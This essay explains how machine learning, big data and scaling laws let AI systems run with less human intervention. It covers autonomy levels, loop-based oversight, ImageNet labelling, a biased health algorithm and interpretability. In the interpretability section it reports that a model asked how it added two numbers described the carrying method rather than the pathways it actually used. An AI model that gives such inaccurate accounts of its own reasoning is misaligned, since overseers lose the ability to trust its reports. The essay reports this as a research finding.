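# How machine learning, large data and cloud computing reduce human intervention in AI systems

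## What it means for a system to work without human intervention

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or judging whether a borrower will repay. For most of the history of computing, either a programmer wrote out the steps for each such judgement or an employee made it. Many AI systems now filter e-mail, steer cars and write software without anyone reviewing most of their individual decisions. The main technical reason is machine learning, which means fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Machine learning has in turn depended on very large collections of data and on cloud computing, the storage and processing that companies run in data centres and customers use over a network.

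A bank that has to decide whether to block a card payment could give the job to a clerk, who looks at the amount, the shop, the country and the customer's past purchases, then blocks the payment or lets it through. The clerk is slow but may notice something that nobody told clerks to look for.

The bank could instead ask a programmer to write rules. One rule might block any payment over 2,000 euros from a country where the customer has never shopped, and another might block the fourth payment within ten minutes. A computer then applies the rules to every payment without human involvement. People make all the decisions in advance, when they write the rules, and the rules catch the frauds they foresaw.

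With machine learning, the bank starts with data, in this case its records of past payments. It labels each record with the correct answer, "fraud" or "genuine", taken perhaps from customers' complaints or its own investigators. During training, a program works through these examples and adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The fitted program is called the model. Running it on a new payment, for which nobody yet knows the answer, is called inference. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI law, give as examples of this method fraud detection from labelled transactions and spam filters that learn from e-mails people have marked as spam or not spam.

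Training usually stops before a model is put to use. According to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross on the technical side of human control, most civilian applications keep training and use separate because combining them leads to more errors. Some systems keep learning during use, so their behaviour changes with the data they receive.

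### Teaching and intervening

People teach an AI system before use by writing its rules, labelling its examples and setting its goal. They also intervene while it runs by choosing, approving, correcting or stopping what it does. Discussions of "less human involvement" tend not to separate these two jobs. The ICRC reports a similar distinction from an expert panel on autonomous weapons, between "control by design" and "control in use".

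The bank example shows why teaching a system should be distinguished from supervising it, since a system can need very little of one and a great deal of the other. A clerk has to decide on every payment, but once rules replace the clerk, people intervene only when a customer complains. Replacing the rules with a learned model doesn't change that, because the computer was already blocking payments on its own. With the model, nobody has to write down what fraud looks like, but people still have to teach it by labelling old payments, choosing which records to include, and deciding how many honest customers' payments the bank will block to stop one thief.

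The same model can require more or less human intervention depending on how its output is used. Suppose it gives a payment a 93% chance of being fraudulent. If the bank shows that number to a clerk, it serves as advice. If the bank connects the model to its blocking mechanism, the payment is stopped automatically. The European Commission similarly treats recruitment software's suggestion about whom to hire as a recommendation while people evaluate it, and as a decision once the system applies it automatically.

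### Autonomy as a choice of design

Autonomy is the degree to which a system operates without human involvement while it is in use. The EU's AI Act includes autonomy in its legal definition of an AI system, which must operate "with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 of the Act explains this phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission interprets this requirement broadly enough to include a program whose data is entered by hand, if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly.

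Researchers agree on the core idea of autonomy but differ over whether it is something a system has or something its developers give it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a decision by the developer, separate from how capable the system is. Both papers concern agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that "agent" still has no standard definition, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, define it differently. OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently on the user's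 behalf, while Anthropic's emphasises the model's control over its own process and its use of tools.

Feng and colleagues make their argument by comparing five versions of one example, in which only the user's role changes. In each version, an agent with the same underlying model and tools shares an ordinary computer with the user. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

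| Role of the user | What the agent does with the request | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search queries, summarises a report on demand, completes lines of code | Plans the inquiry and drives it throughout |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, reads and summarises reports, mentions that it cannot get past a paywall | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, can take over the agent's work at any time |
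| Consultant | Leads the work and asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but cannot take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or access key, or a yes to the format of the final report | Supplies what is missing, accepts or rejects |
| Observer | Produces the finished report, with code and figures | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch |

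When the user's role changes from consultant to approver, most of the choices move to the machine, although a person still has to approve them. An agent that consults may ask what the user wants from a report, while one that only seeks approval has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to accept it. When the user is only an observer, Feng and colleagues doubt that the agent's benefits outweigh its risks in most cases, because small errors can accumulate over many steps with nobody to catch them. They allow for exceptions, such as a sealed-off test environment, or material so complex that the user's interference would make the result worse.

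Feng and colleagues sketched the five agents but did not build them. Existing software supports their main point, however. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents out of language models (models that produce text). Each AutoGen agent has a setting for human input. On "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step; on "terminate", it consults a person only about when to finish; on "never", it does not wait for anyone. Changing this setting changes the agent's autonomy without changing its abilities. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built on AutoGen and placed seven in the class where agents never consult the user. The classification is a little rough. For example, one of the seven contained a component that requires a person, although other components did the actual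 work unsupervised.

Autonomy probably cannot be fully separated from capability. Feng and colleagues also propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy by first letting it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a person gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. A weak agent gets a low level because it needs more help, so the measurement also depends on capability. Capability seems to limit how much autonomy a system can use well, but the developer decides how much it gets and can give it too much.

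### Scales, and where the person stands

Scales like this are much older than language models. They go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their arms and sensors. Its scale has ten levels, which are listed in slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft. The human performs the entire task at the lowest level. At the second level the computer offers options, at the third it also suggests one of them, and at the fourth it selects an action and the human chooses whether to carry it out. The undersea setting matters because, as the ICRC points out, signals deep under the sea and in outer space can take too long for an operator to steer every movement, so the machine has to do some things by itself while a person supervises.

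Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a six-step scale of autonomy, adapted from the one for driverless cars. It runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. The scale is based on how many tasks the machine handles alone and under what circumstances, whereas Feng and colleagues focus on what the user is doing. Both descriptions are useful, but they may rank systems differently. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a system becomes more autonomous only when outside direction and oversight become weaker or less frequent.

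Assigning a single level of autonomy to a whole machine can also mislead. The ICRC notes that in certain armed drones, a human operator directly controls the targeting, while the drone may fly and navigate by itself under supervision. Whether such a drone counts as highly autonomous depends on the function in question. Autonomy also depends on scope. Cihon and colleagues quote guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, under which a fully autonomous system accomplishes its mission without human intervention "within a defined scope". A payment model, for example, can be fully autonomous at blocking payments but have no part in closing accounts.

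A coarser vocabulary, common in law and military affairs, describes a person as in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, processes it and acts. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. For example, a model recommends blocking a payment and a clerk confirms the block. With a human on the loop, the model blocks payments without waiting for approval, while an employee watches and can release a payment or switch the model off. If nobody approves or supervises the model's actions, the human is out of the loop.

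According to the ICRC, a supervisor on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so. In card payments there is hardly ever enough time, because the customer is waiting at the till, so the employee mostly undoes blocks after the fact. A bank can accept this, but the same arrangement gives much less control over a weapon, because nobody can undo a missile launch.

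The three terms don't fit agents well. An approver is in the loop for passwords and the format of the report, but out of it for the many smaller choices in between. Cihon and colleagues raise this difficulty when they ask whether an agent that requires approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that requires it after each mouse click. They answer that it may depend on which kinds of action need approval.

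### Autonomy without learning

A system does not need machine learning to work without human intervention. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting on the dial and switches the heating on or off without further human input. It completes the whole cycle that the ICRC calls "sense-think-act", with a single comparison as the "think" step. Some engineers would call it automatic and reserve "autonomous" for more sophisticated systems. The ICRC finds no clear technical distinction between automatic and autonomous systems, and observes that aircraft autopilots, once considered intelligent, are now considered merely automated.

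Some air defence systems can fire without a person selecting the target. In the systems that the ICRC describes, an operator switches on the autonomous mode, and sensors then detect incoming objects. The software follows a rule written by people and fires at any object moving within a certain range of speeds and on a specific trajectory. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which could select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that weapons of this kind generally ran on simple rule-based software and that almost all of them had a human supervisor who could step in. A landmine also works without human intervention in a rudimentary way, because anything above a certain weight sets it off and the person who laid it does not know who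 the victim will be.

European law leaves most such devices out of its definition of AI. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and the European Commission's examples include a database filter and a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, do count as AI. The definition therefore probably excludes the bank's list of simple rules but covers its learned model, although both block payments without human approval. The Commission also describes a system's capacity to infer its outputs as "key to bring about its autonomy". This may be right for the systems that the Act covers, but it looks too strong as a general claim, since an air-defence system can act without human intervention using a few hand-written thresholds.

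Learning widens the range of tasks a system can do without human intervention. The air defence rule works because its target is easy to describe, since few things move that fast along that path and most of the sky is empty. A pedestrian is much harder to describe. The computer in a car receives grids of numbers from its cameras, and a programmer would have to specify which patterns of numbers represent a person, including a child half hidden by a parked van and a man in a dark raincoat at night. Drivers recognise all of these without being able to say how. The European Commission argues that systems working from predefined rules cannot deal with the complexity of driving, because self-driving cars face "a practically infinite number of possible situations". Machine learning works from examples instead of a description, and people can identify pedestrians in photographs even if they cannot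 define them.

Rules can also control machines much more complex than thermostats. In 2019, according to the ICRC, many of the most advanced robots, including Boston Dynamics' walking humanoid and dog-like machines, did not use machine learning. Machine learning was adopted first for the tasks that were hardest to describe in rules, so self-driving cars of that time generally used it to interpret camera images and relied on traditional rule-based methods to decide how to respond.

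Machine learning also makes it harder for the people in charge to trace a decision. When a bank's system follows written rules, a programmer can find the line that blocked a payment. A learned model has only parameters instead of such lines, and the ICRC warns that neither developer nor user knows what a system of this kind has learned, which makes its outputs much harder to predict.

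## How a system learns to judge from examples

During training, a computer sets a model's parameters by repeating a small correction thousands or millions of times. In supervised learning, the usual method for tasks like fraud detection, every example has a label. Large language models get most of their training without such labels, but the correction is easier to understand in supervised learning.

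In each round, the program makes a prediction for an example. A formula called the loss function compares the prediction with the example's label and gives a larger number the worse the prediction is. The program then computes the gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) compares this procedure, called gradient descent, to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it.

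### One correction, with numbers

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a borrower will default. One of the simplest models for this is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The first input here is always 1, so its weight sets a starting level for all borrowers. The second is the share of the borrower's income that goes to debts, which is 0.6 for the first borrower in the records.

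z = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 0.6

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Both weights (w₁ and w₂) start at zero, so z is 0 and the predicted probability of default, p, is 0.5. The borrower defaulted, so the label is 1. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, here −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The loss ranges from almost zero for a confident correct prediction to a large value for a confident wrong one.

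For logistic regression, the gradient for each weight is the prediction minus the label, multiplied by that weight's input. The prediction was 0.5 too low, so the gradient is −0.5 for the first weight and −0.3 for the second. The program multiplies the gradient by a step size, here 1, and subtracts the result from the weights, which become 0.5 and 0.3. With these weights, z is 0.68, the predicted probability rises to 0.66 and the loss falls to 0.41.

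The next borrower, who spends only 0.1 of her income on debts, repaid her loan. The model gives her a 63% chance of default because the first correction raised the starting level for everyone. Her loss is 0.99, and her correction changes the starting level to −0.13 and the weight on debt to 0.24. The first borrower's predicted risk drops back to 50%, and hers drops to 47%. Her correction undoes most of the first one, but the weight on debt is still positive, so the model ranks the two borrowers in the right order. Over thousands of borrowers, this weight will settle at a clearly positive value if people with heavy debts do default more often.

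In practice, programs usually average the gradient over a small random batch of examples, so each step takes less computation. Hanada adds that changing the batch can also move the parameters out of a poor solution that fits only some of the examples.

### Testing on unseen cases

A model with enough parameters could achieve a low loss on the training examples by memorising every borrower in the records, yet be useless for the next applicant. Engineers call this overfitting. To detect it, they set aside some labelled examples before training and measure the finished model on this test set. Hanada warns against also using the test set to choose between models, because the winner may only suit those examples. Engineers use a third group of examples, the validation set, to make that choice.

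Even a careful test covers only cases like those in the test set. In Hanada's example, several photographs of Siberian huskies in a collection have snow in the background, so training may settle on the pattern "snow means dog". Test photographs from the same collection will contain the same snow and may not expose the mistake. The bank has a similar problem. It has repayment records only for people it lent to, so neither training nor testing covers the applicants it turned away.

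### Why networks have layers

Logistic regression can only add up evidence. Suppose a card payment is suspicious when the customer's card and phone are in different countries, and the model's two inputs are "card abroad" and "phone abroad". If either input alone raises the score above the alarm level, both together raise it further, even though a customer whose card and phone are both abroad is probably on holiday. No choice of weights lets the model flag both kinds of mismatch without also flagging other payments.

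A second layer can do this. One unit in the first layer switches on when at least one of the two is abroad, and another switches on unless both are. A final unit raises the alarm only when both first-layer units are on. Hanada uses the same construction to show how simple units can be combined into any logic circuit. A neural network consists of many such units in layers, and deep learning means training networks with many layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

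Extra layers make the correction harder to compute. A weight in the last layer affects the prediction directly, but an earlier weight affects it only through the layers that follow. Backpropagation solves this by using the chain rule of calculus to work back through the layers from the error at the output.

A very small network shows the arithmetic. It multiplies the first borrower's input, 0.6, by a weight of 0.5 to get 0.3, then multiplies that by a second weight of 2 to get 0.6, which corresponds to a 64.6% chance of default. Since he defaulted, the error is 0.646 − 1, or −0.354. The gradient for the second weight is the error times the number that went into it, −0.354 × 0.3, or −0.106. The error passes back through the second weight to reach the first, so the first weight's gradient is −0.354 × 2 × 0.6, or −0.425. In a large network, a single backward pass computes every weight's gradient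 this way.

Researchers already had this algorithm in the 1980s, but it disappointed them because networks with many layers were very hard to train. In its prologue, the 2017 reprint of the 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) attributes this to a shortage of labelled data and computing power.

### From designed features to learned ones

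A feature is a property of the raw data that a model uses as evidence. In the loan example, someone at the bank decided to calculate the share of income that goes to debts. For photographs, engineers wrote programs to measure features such as the directions of edges in each part of the picture. Machine learning only combined these measurements. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most computer vision researchers thought people had to design features by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

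Evidence against that view came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly competition. Programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2012, the network entered by Krizhevsky and colleagues got all five wrong on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The basic version of this network had 60 million parameters, and training it on about 1.2 million images took five to six days on two graphics processors. It took in the colour values of the pixels with almost no preparation. The first of its eight layers had 96 small detectors, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving across the whole image. After training, many of these responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. Engineers used to program such features by hand, but this network learned them through the same corrections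 that adjusted all its other weights.

The team no longer specified what the network should look for, but they still relied heavily on what they knew about photographs. They designed the network on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere in a picture, so it did not have to learn a separate cat detector for each corner. They also enlarged the training set 2,048-fold with shifted and mirrored copies of the images, because the network overfitted badly without them.

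Error on the benchmark fell quickly, from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, according to *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides by two of ImageNet's creators. They put human error at 5.1%, a figure from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had competed against a network himself. The comparison somewhat favours the machine. The 1,000 categories included 120 breeds of dog, and Li and Deng list such fine distinctions among the causes of human error, along with not knowing that a category existed.

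General-purpose models that also handle text can now recognise most everyday images. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compared six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found all of them strong at recognising objects, telling similar ones apart, counting and reading text in pictures. On chest X-rays and satellite images, several came close to or outperformed specialised systems. The six models were less consistent at visual and spatial reasoning.

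The weakness is much clearer in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tested six models on puzzles such as counting tangled loops or connected shapes. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. The exam is from July and did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since. Still, the results suggest that sight involves more than recognizing objects.

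### The people who supply the labels

ImageNet's organisers collected candidate photographs by typing the name of each category into image search engines. People then had to check whether each photograph showed the object. Li and Deng estimated that checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 categories would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years of continuous work, if three people checked every image at two images a second. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 49,000 workers from 167 countries did the checking between 2007 and 2010. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, classes such labelling as what the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call "ghost work".

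Workers made mistakes and sometimes disagreed, so the organisers put each image to a vote. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), at least ten people voted on a first sample of images from every category, which showed how much agreement that category needed. Confirming that a photograph shows a cat takes few votes, but confirming that it shows a Burmese cat might take five. The organisers then checked 1,500 test images themselves and found five errors, a reported precision of 99.7%.

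A recent and much more thorough check found far more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images should have had more than one label. People in the two checks looked at different images and probably answered different questions. The Mechanical Turk workers only had to confirm a name that the search had already supplied, and a non-expert shown a sidewinder under the name "Saharan horned viper" may well accept it. Volkov and colleagues looked for every category that fitted and revised some of the definitions, so part of the 12% reflects a change in what counts as correct.

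Models can learn the labellers' errors. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that depends less on ImageNet's labels, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02 is still well ahead overall, but on images whose single new label contradicts the old one, it was right only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4. EVA-02 therefore seems to have learned some of the labellers' habits.

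People still label data, though at least in this project the work looks quite different. Volkov and colleagues trained seven people, who worked through related categories together and saw suggestions from several models. The team expected to write the instructions once, but had to keep revising them as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier part of the project, in which difficult images went back to the labellers when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with their labels. In about half of these cases, the labellers adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

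Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone now labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. They also admit that the model's suggestions may sway the labellers. If so, the new labels will partly repeat the models' mistakes, and tests that rely on them will overstate how well those models perform.

### What people still choose

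The bank's options show which jobs pass from people to the training procedure.

| Job | Written rules | Logistic regression | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to predict or detect | People | People | People |
| Choosing the past cases to learn from | Not needed | People | People |
| Supplying the correct answers | Not needed | People or existing records | People or existing records |
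| Designing the features | People | People | Training |
| Deciding how much each feature counts | People | Training | Training |

The first row is easy to overlook because the objective often seems obvious. A bank wants to know which borrowers will default, and its records show which past borrowers did. In many other cases, nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers train the model to predict a proxy, something they can measure instead. Gradient descent then fits the model to the proxy, including the ways the proxy differs from the real goal.

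In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment. This seems reasonable at first, since sick people generally cost more to treat. The program did not use race as an input.

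The researchers obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital and compared them with the patients' actual health. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. This happened because the label was cost, and Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would have shown little wrong.

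To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models had to predict. When the target was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which cut their measure of the bias by 84%. The learning procedure had worked as intended, and the fault was in the target that people had chosen before training.

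### Why parameters are hard to read as reasons

In the two-weight loan model, anyone can see that more debt raises the predicted risk. But the weight doesn't explain why people default, since heavy debt may reflect an illness or a divorce that the bank never recorded. A deep network is much harder to interpret. No single weight in the 2012 network means "fur" or "wheel", and in such networks one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A list of all 60 million parameters would describe the calculation completely, but it wouldn't give anyone a usable reason for the answer.

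Interpretability researchers try to recover the features and steps inside a trained network. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry matches an idea that a person can name.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated internal features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is fairly strong evidence that the model identified the state as a step towards the answer, because changing the features changed the answer in the predicted way.

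The same study shows why asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of the mechanism.

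These tools have not always been useful in practice either. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders. A simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity did better, and the team made this research a lower priority. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, still counts interpretability among the subjects that need more theoretical tools. Researchers can trace some of the steps behind some answers, but they can't yet give a refused borrower a complete and reliable list of a large network's reasons.

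People can still find serious faults in a model without reading its parameters. Obermeyer and colleagues did so by comparing the health program's scores with the patients' later illnesses. They needed the scores, the patients' medical records and a decision to check the scores against illness rather than cost.

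## What large data adds

After training on only two borrowers, the loan model's weights depended heavily on which borrower came first. The weights would be steadier with a few thousand borrowers, and with millions the model could also learn about small groups among them.

More examples cover rarer cases. Suppose one card payment in 10,000 is part of a fraud in which a thief tests the card with a tiny purchase before making a large one. A bank that trains a model on 1,000 payments has less than a 10% chance of including even one such payment. With a million payments, it will have about a hundred.

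More examples also weaken patterns that arise by chance. If 10% of all borrowers default, the rate among 50 borrowers born in March will typically be off by about four percentage points, and the model may treat the month of birth as evidence. Among 5,000 such borrowers, the typical error is 0.4 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many records make it ten times smaller.

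Engineers call a dataset big data when it is too large for one machine to store or process. Such datasets are usually by-products of other activity. For example, a bank records payments to settle them, and people write web pages for other people to read.

### Data against algorithms

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), the Microsoft researchers Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Researchers usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained theirs on up to a billion, and the learning methods they compared were still improving at that size. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its spending between developing algorithms and collecting text.

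Banko and Brill didn't need anyone to label their examples because they could assume that edited text already contained the right word. The program only had to predict that word from the surrounding words.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded because people already produced transcripts and translations for their own purposes, which gave researchers plenty of examples. They also argued that a simple model with a great deal of data beats an elaborate model with less. Later results supported their point about data more than their preference for simple models, since the largest gains from more text came with very large neural networks.

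### Text that supplies its own answers

A language model can learn from a sentence such as "The bank refused the loan because the borrower had missed payments." Given "The bank refused the", the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives "loan" a probability of 20%, its loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters to make "loan" more likely after those words. The same process applies to every other word after the first, so this sentence of eleven words provides ten examples.

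This is self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the data. The model is corrected as it would be with labelled loans or photographs, but nobody has to label anything. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) equates one token with about 0.8 English words.

Training sets can be much larger when people don't have to label them. Checking ImageNet's photographs took 49,000 workers. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, trained on 1.4 trillion unlabelled tokens. A person labelling one token a second without stopping would need about 44,000 years to label them all.

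Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict the next word. Grammar and knowledge of what banks do both help to predict "loan" in a sentence about a bank, and arithmetic helps to predict the last number in a worked sum. The model learns these things only as far as they help it predict the text. It learns common mistakes in the same way, because the "correct" answer is whatever the writer wrote.

People also still choose the text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the data used to train the language model Chinchilla. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only about a fifth of the team's news collection. Nobody labelled the articles, but people decided how much to use each source.

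### One model for many tasks

A bank that wanted to sort customers' e-mails into complaints and questions used to need thousands of labelled e-mails and a model trained for that job. Translating the e-mails required another dataset and another model. With a pretrained language model, an employee can describe the task in a sentence or two and add a few examples if necessary, and the model continues the text with its answer. The same model can translate the e-mails when given a different instruction, with no change to its parameters.

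For more demanding work, developers fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of examples. This set can be very small. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Olmo3-7B, an openly available model, on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Many passes over 200 solutions improved its reasoning more than a single pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. Two hundred examples can hardly teach a model mathematics from nothing, so the fine-tuning probably drew on what the model had learned in pretraining.

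Companies also fine-tune general assistants, because a model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. People write sample answers for this, and their ratings of the model's answers can serve as a reward. So the bank avoids most of the labelling and training for each new task, although its staff still have to say what they want and check whether the model does it. The pretrained model's faults also carry over to the bank's tools. If the model handles a dialect badly, the e-mail sorter and the translator may too.

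### How much more text helps

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results.

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of a perfect model, which is above zero because a writer could often have chosen another word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

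For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Doubling the text cuts the third term to 0.134 and the loss to about 1.91. The geometric average of the probability the model gives to the actual next token rises from about 14.4% to 14.8%. Halving the third term would take about twelve times as much text.

The formula shows that developers had been using too little text. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla took about the same amount of computation to train, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computing power should increase parameters and text in equal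 proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter.

That ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so companies with many users often use a ratio far above 20. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on ten times the recommended amount of text.

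### How far to trust the formula

The original constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got different constants:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents had made the published formula worse still. The two versions give these losses for a model with 70 billion parameters:

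| Training text | Original formula | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 2.8 trillion tokens | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.91 |

The last row corresponds to an estimate of all usable public text. Expanding Chinchilla's training set to that size lowers the loss about half as much under the re-estimate as under the original formula. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the training runs used to fit the formula had at most about 500 billion tokens.

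The advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the original constants. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their own estimates of the constants support this ratio, whereas the original ones imply about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They repeated the analysis with three ways of counting, and the best ratio stayed near 20. However, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted a different form of the law to Chinchilla's runs and got about 36, so the exact number depends on the method.

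Forecasts for much larger models are far less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the predicted computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Imperfect fitting explained only part of this difference. In an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

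Small experiments can also hide the pattern altogether. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many different settings, such as the step size in gradient descent. They saw no scaling law when they tried four settings per model size, but found an accurate one with 256. This suggests that some scaling laws appear to fail only because the models were poorly tuned. People therefore still have to do a lot of experimental work before they can trust a forecast.

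### Loss and the ability to act

Loss measures how well a model predicts text on average, but whether an action is useful can depend on a single token. Suppose a model writes a payment instruction of 1,000 tokens and gives the correct digit at one place in the account number a probability of 1% instead of 99%. That mistake sends the money to the wrong account, but it raises the average loss by less than 0.005, a fraction of the reduction Chinchilla would get from twice as much training text.

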